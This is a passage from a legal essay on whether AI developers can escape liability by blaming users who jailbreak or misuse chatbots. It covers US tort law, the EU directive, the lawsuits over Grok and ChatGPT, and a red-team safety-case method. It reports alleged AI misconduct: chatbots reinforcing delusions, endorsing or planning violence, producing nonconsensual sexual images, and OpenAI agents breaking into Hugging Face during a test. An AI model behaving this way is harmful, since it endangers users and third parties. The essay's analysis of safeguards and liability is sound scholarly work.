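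A federal judge has refused to pause a related case, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, while the state courts proceed. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, is suing OpenAI over his death. Daily Journal (2026) reports that Judge Seeborg found "substantial doubt" on 13 April that the state litigation would settle all the issues in the federal case. The decision was about timing, not fault, but it means that a federal court may rule on a product claim against ChatGPT before the California judge does.

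When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for the cases to be coordinated, they predicted that OpenAI would raise the same defences in all eight. But the facts behind a misuse defence will vary widely. Many of the complaints describe a chatbot that flattered users, imitated human feeling and reinforced their delusions, and a user can have such a conversation without circumventing any safeguard.

In the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, his family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. These are one side's allegations, and the full logs may look different. If the allegations are accurate, OpenAI would have to argue that a conversation about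 how to live was misuse, which would be much harder than showing that someone had disguised a request. The lawyers expect the Habib case and two others filed the same week to join the coordinated proceeding.

On 14 October 2026, eight states, including Arizona and Nebraska, sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. In their complaints, the states also mention that some guardrails are easy to circumvent. Blaming users is a poor answer to that point, because the easier a safeguard is to defeat, the more misleading it would be to advertise the product as safe.

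### Why it matters whether a chatbot is a product

The misuse instruction, the consumer test and the risk-benefit test are all part of product liability law. If a chatbot is a service, the injured person can usually claim only for negligence or under other laws such as consumer protection, and has to prove that the developer was careless. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) says that treating chatbots as products would bring in a body of law that some call "highly punitive". Developers therefore have good reason to contest product status, and in the coordinated cases OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings.

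The leading decision so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI over her son's death. The company argued that its chatbot was a service, but in 2025 a federal court in Florida treated it as a product for her product claims because she complained about specific design features. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) adds that this applied only to the extent that the claims arose from the design rather than from ideas or expression. The judge was deciding whether the case could continue, so the ruling did not find the chatbot defective. It also does not bind judges in California.

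According to Chambers, courts increasingly ask whether a particular software feature works like part of a product, such as a safety mechanism, rather than whether software in general is a product. Courts have taken both approaches in social media cases. National Law Review reports that a Californian judge dismissed a design claim in 2023 because Facebook was more like a service, but later that year a federal judge in the same state examined the disputed features one by one.

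The feature-by-feature approach suits claims about jailbreaks. A claimant can say how a safety mechanism, such as a filter or an age check, failed without asking the court to treat each sentence the model writes as a product. The developer will reply that the harm came from the words. That reply is strongest when the claimant complains that the chatbot expressed a dangerous idea. It is weakest when the developer had decided that its model should not give a certain answer and the measure meant to prevent it did not work.

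OpenAI and other developers may also raise two defences that do not depend on misuse. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from civil claims over content that someone else has provided. That protection does not cover content the company helped to create, and the model generates the answer, though a developer could argue that the user's prompt produced it. In *Garcia*, Character.AI relied instead on the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's output. The court let the company invoke its users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was protected speech. If a higher court accepted either defence, a claim could fail even if the safeguards were weak.

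### The European Union's new directive

The European Union has settled by legislation much of what American courts are still arguing about. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 product liability law, and Article 4 includes software in its definition of a product. The recitals, an explanatory introduction that courts use to interpret the articles, name AI systems as software and treat software as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. They exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is only information, but the claimant would reply that the defect lies in the system that produced it.

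The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still cover earlier products, but a substantial modification, including one made by a software update, can bring an existing model under the new rules. Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, its courts must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured person cannot normally enforce the directive directly against a private company.

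Under Article 10, the claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. Article 7 calls a product defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is intended for. According to the recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children.

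This probably covers a 15-year-old who tells a chatbot that a question is for a story. An adult who spends two evenings looking for a way past a refusal is a harder case, because that misuse may be foreseeable and still unreasonable. European law may therefore be more favourable than California's to a developer whose safeguards only a determined adult could bypass. Comparing the model with other companies' would help the claimant show what safety people can expect, but under Article 7 a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

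Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, manufacturers can normally escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. Article 11 removes that exemption if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, and this was within the manufacturer's control. Article 4 defines control to include the ability to supply updates. The developer of a hosted model therefore cannot defend itself by showing that nobody knew of a jailbreak on the day of release if it left the weakness open for months afterwards. The position is less clear for open-weight models, since the developer cannot update other people's copies.

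A developer can still rely on Article 11, which exempts a manufacturer from liability if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Member states may restrict this exemption. For a new kind of attack, it could protect the developer in many of the cases where unforeseeable misuse would be a defence in California. It would not cover a known technique that the developer had failed to test, because the exemption depends on what could have been discovered rather than what the company knew.

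The directive does not cover many of the losses that jailbreaks cause. Only individuals can claim, and they can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not for damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The owner of the warehouse whose refrigeration Cole shut down could not use the directive to recover the $400,000 lost in spoiled food.

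For those it does cover, Article 13 does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, although national law may let the manufacturer recover some of the compensation from the third party. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability that made the product less safe than the public was entitled to expect. But if the injured person was also at fault, a court may reduce the compensation or refuse it entirely. A user who jailbreaks a defective chatbot and comes to harm could therefore lose the whole claim, while a stranger injured through the same jailbreak could recover in full. The developer cannot avoid this liability through its terms of use, because Article 15 prevents manufacturers from excluding or limiting their liability to injured people by contract.

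## When the user harms someone else

When a jailbreaker injures a stranger, the developer cannot accuse the victim of misconduct, because the victim wrote no prompts and broke no terms of use. The developer can still blame the user, since courts in tort cases sometimes treat a later crime as a superseding cause, which ends the responsibility of anyone who carelessly made the crime possible. This rule does not cover crimes that the careless party should have guarded against, and most complaints about weak safeguards probably fall within that exception.

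### When a later crime ends responsibility

Under section 448 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), another of the American Law Institute's summaries, if someone's carelessness gives a criminal an opportunity, the crime is a superseding cause unless the careless person should have realised that somebody might take the opportunity. Section 449 adds that a crime does not end liability if the likelihood of that crime is one of the hazards that made the conduct careless. Without this exception, a duty to guard against crime would be worthless, because the crime would always end liability for breaching the duty.

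Section 34 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* (2010) limits liability to harm that results from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. A contractor who leaves a trench uncovered is liable to a pedestrian who falls in. But if a robber throws his victim into the trench, the contractor can argue that people cover trenches to prevent accidents, not assaults.

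In the warehouse example, Alder's only reason to block sabotage programs is that someone might use them for sabotage. If Alder was careless about blocking them, it was careless because of the risk of a crime like Cole's, so it remains liable under section 449. If it was careful, the claim fails for lack of breach and Alder does not need the doctrine. A developer that says the user's act was the legal cause is therefore relying heavily on its claim that it took reasonable care.

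The doctrine still helps a developer whose carelessness risked a different kind of harm. Suppose Alder was careless only about its filter against copied books, and Cole exploited a gap in that filter to get the sabotage program. Alder was careless because it risked copyright infringement, so a court could treat the sabotage as outside that risk.

*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), decided by California's supreme court, is a leading case on enabling another person's wrong. A Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, and its driver died. The court upheld the verdict against the station because reckless driving by young listeners was the danger its contest had created. The teenagers did not mean to hurt anyone, but section 449 also applies to deliberate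 crimes.

The station had created the danger, whereas a developer may say that it merely failed to stop someone else. A person who did not create a danger generally has no duty to protect others from a third party's wrongdoing. California's supreme court confirmed in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that such a duty normally requires a special relationship, such as that between a landlord and a tenant. The warehouse owner would answer that Alder's model wrote the program. This is convincing if Cole could not have written the program, but much less so if the model repeated something that any search engine would have found.

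### Guns, landlords and stolen trucks

The most attractive comparison for developers is with gun makers. A gun works as its maker intended when a murderer fires it, and courts have been reluctant to hold the maker responsible. In *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A.* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty of care to the victims of shootings with illegally obtained guns. The court reasoned that too many steps separated the makers from the shootings, and that the claimants had not shown that different marketing would have prevented them.

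The newer Restatement is similarly cautious about ordinary sales. According to a comment that Ramakrishnan quotes, it would be "troublesome" simply to start letting juries decide claims that a shop should have screened people buying cars or guns, and car dealers have no duty to find out whether customers hold valid driving licences.

Congress went further in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over other people's crimes. Its exceptions include suits against a seller who supplies someone it should know is dangerous and against a company that knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns. Claims over defective guns can also proceed, but if someone committed a crime by deliberately firing the gun, the Act treats that person's act as the sole legal cause. The victim therefore cannot argue, as they could under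 ordinary tort law, that the shooting was the hazard the maker should have guarded against.

The Act comes close to writing the circumvention argument into law, but it covers only firearms and ammunition, so AI developers cannot use it. It also does not always protect gun makers from suit. In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), Connecticut's supreme court let families of victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting sue over the marketing of the rifle under the state's unfair trade practices law, and the maker's insurers later settled for $73 million. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), however, the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that gun makers aided illegal sales.

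The comparison with guns fails for hosted models because a gun manufacturer cannot see who is holding its gun or stop it from firing, while the developer of a hosted model receives every request and can refuse it. A developer that keeps serving an account after its monitoring has flagged plans for an attack looks more like a shop that sells ammunition to a customer who has just said he plans to kill someone. The comparison suits open-weight models better, since their developers lose control of them on release.

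Landlords have control that gun makers lack. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue Apartment Corp.* (1970), a federal appeals court in Washington held a landlord responsible for failing to protect a tenant from an assault in a shared hallway. The landlord knew crime in the building was rising but had let security decline, and no tenant could secure the hallway alone. A developer is in a similar position when jailbreaks for its model circulate publicly, because only the developer can repair a hosted model. But the landlord owed this duty to a tenant, whereas the warehouse owner has no relationship with Alder.

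Later landlord cases show how courts might set the level of precaution. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), California's supreme court held that a landlord need not hire security guards unless violent crime is highly foreseeable, which usually requires similar earlier incidents. A landlord may have to take less expensive measures even when crime is less foreseeable. By that reasoning, a developer might have to block a jailbreak phrase after a single report, but rebuild a filter only after repeated failures.

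People who keep wild animals or use explosives are often strictly liable for the harm that follows, but courts have generally not extended this rule to companies that sell dangerous things. Ramakrishnan cites *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), in which Oregon's supreme court said that for strict liability to apply, the danger must be inherent in the activity, not the result of improper use. In *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), where a man had used his parents' gun to shoot a woman, North Carolina's supreme court similarly held that possessing something legal but dangerous does not make the owner automatically liable when someone else uses it illegally.

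A claimant could argue that the developer of a hosted model is a keeper rather than a seller, because it never hands the model over. Some scholars would therefore impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan objects that the newer Restatement does not treat an activity in common use as abnormally dangerous, and that many companies will soon offer such models. He also doubts that courts could draw a clear line between a model that attacks power stations by itself and one that finds flaws in simple code. But legislators have already drawn similar lines. He notes that California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their precautions against certain dangerous misuse.

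Stolen vehicles are a better comparison for harm done with stolen model weights. In *Palma v. U.S. Industrial Fasteners* (1984), a company left a truck unlocked overnight in a high-crime area with the key in the ignition, and a thief injured someone with it. California's supreme court allowed the claim against the company to go ahead. A developer that failed to secure its model's weights would be in much the same position if criminals stole them, because the missing protection should have prevented the theft.

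### How far scholars would extend liability

The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng has argued that specific applications should create liability but general-purpose models should not. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers owe nothing for enabling misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible", but he considers it equally implausible to hold them strictly liable for all misuse. In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steals the money in it. It would be strange to hold the developer liable merely because its model taught programming well.

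Ramakrishnan's main argument is that a developer who must pay for all the harm a model does, but can charge for only part of the benefit, will make the model refuse too many requests. Suppose a user asks for code that is probably harmless but could injure someone. Under strict liability, the developer would have a strong incentive to refuse, even if answering would do more good than harm on average. Some scholars suggest subsidising AI companies to compensate for this. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision about that request, and that subsidising useful answers one by one would be extremely hard to administer.

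The strongest objection is that someone else then bears the cost of those benefits. If Alder took reasonable care and Cole is bankrupt, the warehouse owner loses $400,000 so that other people can have a more helpful assistant. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), which Ramakrishnan cites, an English judge argued instead that the owner of a profitable but dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does, and that if the machine cannot earn enough to pay, the public is better off without it. Ramakrishnan answers that markets do not work so neatly, since fear of liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market. This explains why courts might prefer a negligence rule, but the warehouse owner would still bear the loss.

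Ramakrishnan also suggests that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early, for example by ruling that the developer owed no duty. But a judge who dismisses a case before the claimant can see the developer's test results may never learn whether the developer ignored a known jailbreak. Ramakrishnan does not want developers to face only minimal liability, but he leaves the exact limits of liability for misuse to later work. His example of the programming teacher is also an easier case than a jailbreak, because the model did what its developer wanted and nobody defeated a safeguard.

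In an earlier report for RAND, an American research institute, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey tried to predict what courts would do. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024) concluded that developers face significant exposure when third parties misuse their models, especially if their safety practices fall behind the best in the industry. It also expected considerable uncertainty and marked differences between states. The gun cases are the main reason to doubt that the exposure is significant in every state. A state that follows *Hamilton* could hold that a developer owes no duty to strangers, in which case a jury would never consider its safety practices. The two works are not independent, since Ramakrishnan was an author of both.

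*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article published by the Institute for Law and AI, deals more directly with developers who call a harm unforeseeable. It considers AI agents that injure someone in an unexpected way. The article rejects the idea that AI is unpredictable by nature and blames developers for choosing accuracy and efficiency over systems that people can understand. It recommends that courts adopt clear rules in the claimant's favour on whether a duty exists, but still examine the facts closely when deciding breach and proximate cause.

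This argument would stop a developer from ending a jailbreak case early by saying that no one could have predicted the exact prompt. One objection is that nobody yet knows how to build an equally capable model that people can fully understand, so developers may not have had the choice. The argument also fits misuse less well than it fits autonomous agents, because a jailbreaker looks for behaviour the developer did not expect. California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, involves the kind of case the article addresses, since OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. According to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state says the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, and OpenAI has no user to blame for it.

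Krook makes the argument most favourable to developers, mainly about English criminal law. Because a jailbroken model acts outside its developer's safety instructions, the developer can say that it did not intend the crime. This is a good answer to a charge that requires intent. In a civil case, it would also help against a claim that the developer deliberately assisted the user or a demand for punitive damages.

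It does not answer a negligence claim, which by definition concerns harm that nobody intended. Krook recognises this and says that red-teaming records could show that the developer knew of the danger. He thinks a developer could be negligent if it foresaw a cyberattack and installed no safety features. That sets the standard too low, because a developer can also be careless about the safeguards it does install. If Alder's testers had broken a filter in ten minutes and Alder had released the model anyway, the filter would hardly prove that Alder had taken care.

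Krook also compares jailbreaking to altering a product after its sale, which can defeat a product liability claim in the United States. But a user who only writes prompts doesn't alter the model itself.

### The suits over Grok's images

The largest group of third-party claims concerns sexualised images that users made with Grok. Its developer, formerly xAI and now SpaceXSI, blames the users. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes the company's statement that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the image tool and that it had acted promptly to tighten protections. The company's written rules prohibited sexual images of real people without their consent, but most of the allegations describe users who simply asked for the images.

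In a proposed class action in San José, three of the four claimants are X users who say Grok produced altered images of them within days of their posting ordinary photographs in January 2026. According to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), they say users gave Grok instructions such as "Remove her clothes". That prompt is undisguised, so if it worked, there was no safeguard for the user to defeat. The fourth claimant, who is not alleged to be an X user, says her father used Grok to alter images of her as a minor.

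Baltimore makes a similar case under its consumer protection ordinance. In its complaint of 24 March, *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), the city says that Grok would undress people in photographs "with minimal prompting". It cites an "edit image" button on X and a "Spicy" mode for sexually explicit images. It also cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, roughly three a second. The estimate does not show how many of those images lacked consent, but like Common Sense Media's hourly figures, it suggests ordinary use rather than circumvention.

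The city also argues that Grok is the creator of the images rather than a passive tool, because users supply so little of the detail. This resembles the Munich court's reasoning about song lyrics, though here the user often supplies the photograph and always chooses the victim. It would be fair to say that the user and Grok are each partly responsible for the image, which is enough to defeat a developer's claim that the user alone produced it.

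The Labour MP Jess Asato has sued xAI in London over images of her that users made after she criticised Grok in January. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports that the claim relies on data protection law and misuse of private information, and that she wants a court order to stop Grok from producing such images of her. The law firm Slaughter and May says the claim is believed to be the first of its kind under English law.

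Asato disputes the company's explanation. In a statement in Quartz (2026), she says Grok's ability to make these images is a design choice, "not an accident, nor misuse". Tests by the news agency Reuters support her on this point. The Jerusalem Post reports that in early February, after the company had introduced new restrictions, Grok still produced sexualised images when testers openly told it that the people shown had not consented.

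The position is less clear in the suit by Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children. She alleges that Grok altered photographs of her, including some from her childhood. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she says she asked publicly and privately for the images to be removed, without success. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) notes that she is suing only the company and has not identified the users who wrote the prompts. Her claims include defective design, negligence and public nuisance.

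Without those prompts, a court cannot tell whether anyone bypassed a safeguard to make the images. Her requests to the company may matter more. Once she had complained, the company could no longer say it did not expect anyone to make such images of her, and it would have a much harder time blaming users alone for any later ones.

Jailbreaking is more prominent in the suit Virginia filed on 23 November 2026, the same day Oregon filed a similar one. According to Rankin, Virginia alleges that users openly traded jailbreak prompts to get past Grok's limits on sexual images and that the companies did not promptly fix the weaknesses. Some users, then, did deliberately circumvent a safeguard, but if the prompts were public and the companies left them working, later users exploited a weakness that the companies knew or should have known about. Under section 449 of the older Restatement, it would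 be hard to call those users' acts a superseding cause.

Most of Virginia's case, however, concerns what the companies chose to allow. The state says they told Grok in its system prompt to "assume good intent" and placed few restrictions on sexual content. It calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". If the state can prove that, the companies cannot claim they took reasonable care.

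Virginia and Oregon are suing under consumer protection laws, which makes the users' crimes less useful as a defence. Virginia has to show that the companies misled consumers, for example by saying they had introduced safeguards when users could still make the images through a separate app. If the companies' statements were misleading, a user's later crime with Grok does not change that. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation and an order that the companies give up the profits. The *Soto* families used the same kind of law to overcome the gun makers' immunity.

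The reported rulings in the private suits concern where and when the cases should proceed, not whether users or the company are responsible. In September 2026, the judge in San José refused to pause the class action or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in July that a New York judge would not delay the transfer to Texas of what appears to be St. Clair's case. The company is also suing her in Texas, arguing that she broke its terms of service by filing her suit in New York.

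States can also avoid the question of whether the user is to blame by banning the feature itself. Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology, and Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that in September a federal judge denied xAI's request to block the ban. The judge found that the state's interest in protecting the public from such images clearly outweighed the company's objections.

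### Violence

In the cases about violence, OpenAI has relied less on circumvention than on what it could have known. In the suit over the Florida State University shooting, it argues that it did not know the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. Circumvention can support that argument, because a user who hides a violent purpose makes the danger harder for the developer to recognise. A user who states the purpose openly has not circumvented anything. The developer's defence is strongest when the disguise was good enough to deceive a careful system from the first message. If the model refused several requests before complying, the log would be evidence that the developer's own safeguards had detected the danger.

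Many of the claimants describe conversations in which the user hid very little. First County Bank, the executor for Suzanne Adams, alleges that before her son killed her, ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him. In a November 2026 case, ChatGPT allegedly fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. OpenAI may have logs that contradict these accounts, but as alleged, the chatbot made the danger worse without anyone tricking it.

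Krook cites a 2026 study in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as people planning attacks and asked ten chatbots about targets and weapons. Eight of the ten assisted in more than half of their responses. This makes it hard for a developer to argue that violent users must first defeat its safeguards. However, the study does not show that any real attacker succeeded because of a chatbot, and a claimant would still have to prove that the help made a difference.

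An English criminal case shows that a chatbot's encouragement can matter as much as the information it provides. Jaswant Singh Chail told his Replika companion chatbot that he planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, and it replied that this was "very wise". He then entered the grounds of one of her residences with a crossbow. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason for his crime but did not consider whether the company that made it was liable. The company could not have argued that Chail disguised his purpose, because he had told the chatbot exactly what he intended.

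### Defamation and induced falsehoods

In defamation cases, the person who prompted the false statement may also be the person suing over it. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, alleging that its AI models had falsely accused him of serious crimes, including sexual assault. In its motion to dismiss the following month, Google argued that he had misused tools meant for developers to induce the errors, and that he had not identified the prompts or anyone misled by the false statements.

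If Google is right about the facts, its argument is stronger than it would be in an injury case. Defamation requires that someone other than the claimant received the statement, and a claimant who arranged for a false statement in order to sue over it may have consented to it. But Starbuck also said that people who believed some of the accusations had approached him. If Google's models gave those people the accusations in response to ordinary questions, his own experiments would not excuse Google for those answers.

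In a related case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The journalist had received several warnings about errors and did not believe the accusation, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless or that he had suffered any loss. The judge did not need to find that the journalist had tricked the chatbot.

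The result might have been different if the journalist had believed the accusation and published it. Someone who makes a defamatory statement can be liable when others repeat it, if the repetition was reasonably foreseeable. A developer could expect a reader to pass on an accusation given in answer to a simple question about a named person. It would have much less reason to expect this from a user who had spent an hour trying to make the model say something false, since that user would know where the accusation came from. If that user posted it as fact anyway, they would be mainly responsible for the damage to the victim's reputation.

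## What reasonable care in building safeguards requires

A developer that took reasonable care is not negligent, whatever the user did. If Alder's safeguards met that standard, the warehouse owner's negligence claim fails for lack of a breach, and would fail even if Cole had asked for the sabotage program in plain words and the model had unexpectedly supplied it. If the safeguards fell short, Cole's forty disguised requests may help Alder dispute causation, but they do not show that Alder was careful. They are evidence only of how much effort it took to defeat the safeguards, though a safeguard that took an expert weeks to defeat is more likely to have been reasonable than one that failed at the second request.

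Reasonable care is not in itself a defence to a strict liability claim, but much of the evidence of care is also relevant when the test for a defective design weighs risks against benefits. A developer that tried three stronger filters and found that each blocked too many harmless requests has evidence that no reasonable alternative existed. However, California's risk-benefit test puts the burden of justifying the design on the manufacturer, so a developer could win the negligence claim and lose the product claim if the evidence is evenly balanced. Records of careful testing help least under the state's consumer expectations test, because ordinary users do not know about them.

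### The Hand formula

American courts often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor while the employee who should have been watching it was ashore, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. He reasoned that a company must take a precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

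*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose Alder could add a filter that costs $2 million a year. Without it, Alder expects users to cause 40 harmful incidents a year with its model, averaging $100,000 each, or $4 million in total. If the filter would prevent 60 per cent of them, it saves $2.4 million, and Alder is careless not to install it. If the filter would prevent only 40 per cent, it saves $1.6 million, and Alder may leave it out.

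The burden also includes the cost of refusing legitimate requests. If the filter wrongly blocked 250,000 requests a year and each refusal cost the user $2 in lost time, the burden would rise to $2.5 million. Even the filter that prevents 60 per cent of incidents would then cost more than it saved.

The answer changes again if a cheaper filter is available. Leaving aside wrongly blocked requests, suppose a $300,000 filter would prevent 45 per cent of the incidents, saving $1.8 million. Choosing the $2 million filter instead would save only $600,000 more but cost an extra $1.7 million. Alder would have to install the cheaper filter but not the expensive one, even though the expensive one looked worthwhile on its own.

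A court will rarely know most of these numbers. Alder's accounts will show what a filter costs, but nobody keeps a reliable count of injuries caused by jailbreaks, and some victims never learn that a chatbot was involved. The share of incidents a filter would prevent is harder still to estimate. A filter that blocks 99 attempts in 100 may prevent far fewer than 99 per cent of the injuries, because determined users try again and others find the same help elsewhere. The court would also mostly have to guess the value of useful answers that the model refused to give.

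For catastrophes, the formula can justify almost any budget for safeguards. Removing a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a $100 billion loss is worth $100,000 a year. If the chance is one in ten thousand, removing it is worth $10 million a year, and no experiment could show a jury which estimate was right.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that an AI system's own risk assessments could supply the missing probabilities, since many systems score messages for possible violations and keep the results. Those scores would be good evidence of what the company's systems had flagged. But a score of 0.9 from a content filter usually means that a message probably breaks a rule, not that there is a 90 per cent chance someone will be hurt.

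The formula is most useful when the burden is obviously small. If a jailbreak is circulating publicly and an engineer could block it in an afternoon, a jury doesn't need precise figures to decide that Alder should have blocked it. Anthropic has made its own filters much cheaper to run, so cost is now a weaker excuse for having none.

### What a developer can show

To show that it took care, a developer would normally start with evidence of red-teaming before release. The most useful records show who attacked the model, which subjects they tested, how long they spent, what tools they used, and what the company changed as a result. A report that testers "found no critical issues" after two days is weak evidence if they tried only well-known prompts.

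The developer would also want to show when it received a report of each jailbreak, when it released a fix and whether it then tried variations of the attack. Monitoring records could show that the developer noticed suspicious accounts and closed them. In Alder's case, they might instead show that Cole's requests produced no alert.

Tests by outsiders usually deserve more weight than the company's own, provided the outsiders had enough access and tested the version that customers used. The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5, for example, did not cover the final safeguards, so it is weaker evidence about the version OpenAI released to the public.

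A developer can also defend its safeguards by comparing them with its competitors'. If its model resisted the same attacks better than any other, a claimant will struggle to argue that a reasonable company would have done more. But following industry practice does not always amount to reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug companies supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner responsible, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. If every chatbot company neglected a cheap and effective filter, they could all be negligent.

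The comparison can also count against the leading laboratories. Under section 12 of the 2010 *Restatement* on physical harm, courts consider a defendant's superior skill and knowledge. A developer that employs some of the world's best safety researchers is therefore not entitled to be judged as if it were a start-up.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

Evidence that a developer worked on safeguards does not show that the work was enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might try to prove that it did enough. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards.

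The developer first sets a maximum acceptable risk, such as a number of expected deaths or an amount of damage per year. It then describes the attacker it has in mind as a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Experts write a set of requests that this person would need the assistant to answer.

A red team tries to get those answers. The developer grades each one from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as the unprotected model's answer). For each tester, it plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. Account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer does not enforce them during the test. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round a ban, and the developer adds that time to a tester's total for each ban the tester would have received.

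The developer then converts the delay into an estimate of risk. If attackers make *a* attempts a year and each success causes damage *D*, the expected yearly harm is:

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) *dt*

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days of work, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep working. The integral is the average chance that an attempt succeeds. Safeguards reduce this chance by making each stage take longer. Suppose an attacker needs 50 answers and can use five a day. With an unprotected model, that takes 10 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success, and many attackers will have given up by then.

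Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year and each success causes $50 million in damage. If the average chance of success is 1 per cent without the assistant, the expected harm is $10 million a year. If an assistant without safeguards raised that chance to 5 per cent, the expected harm would rise to $50 million. With safeguards that limited the chance to 1.4 per cent, it would be $14 million. The assistant with safeguards therefore adds $4 million a year in expected harm, and the developer may release it only if that is below the limit it set at the start.

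Testing continues after release, because many more people can then look for weaknesses. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month was enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices still needed time to carry out an attack.

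Finally, the developer assembles the argument, which has to show that the assistant is dangerous only in the way the developer studied, that the tests do not understate the danger, and that the safeguards will stay in place. Some of the supporting evidence would be persuasive in court. For example, the red team earns large sums for breaking the safeguards and owns no shares in the company. Much of the rest is "expert assessment", and a claimant's lawyer would ask who the experts were and who paid them.

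Clymer and colleagues call their risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say this kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, or when the harm comes too quickly for the developer to respond. Such an argument would therefore do little to help a developer whose chatbot gave one dangerous answer to a suicidal teenager.

A court also does not have to accept the limit that the developer chose. If the assistant adds $4 million of expected harm a year and the limit is $5 million, the safety case succeeds. Under the Hand formula, the developer would still be careless if another filter, costing $200,000, would have prevented half of that harm. The average is also of little use to an individual claimant, who needs to know whether this particular attacker would have succeeded without the assistant. Even so, a developer with a safety case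 has written down its assumptions before anything went wrong, which makes them easier for a court to examine and harder for the developer to adjust afterwards.

### Why testing records cut both ways

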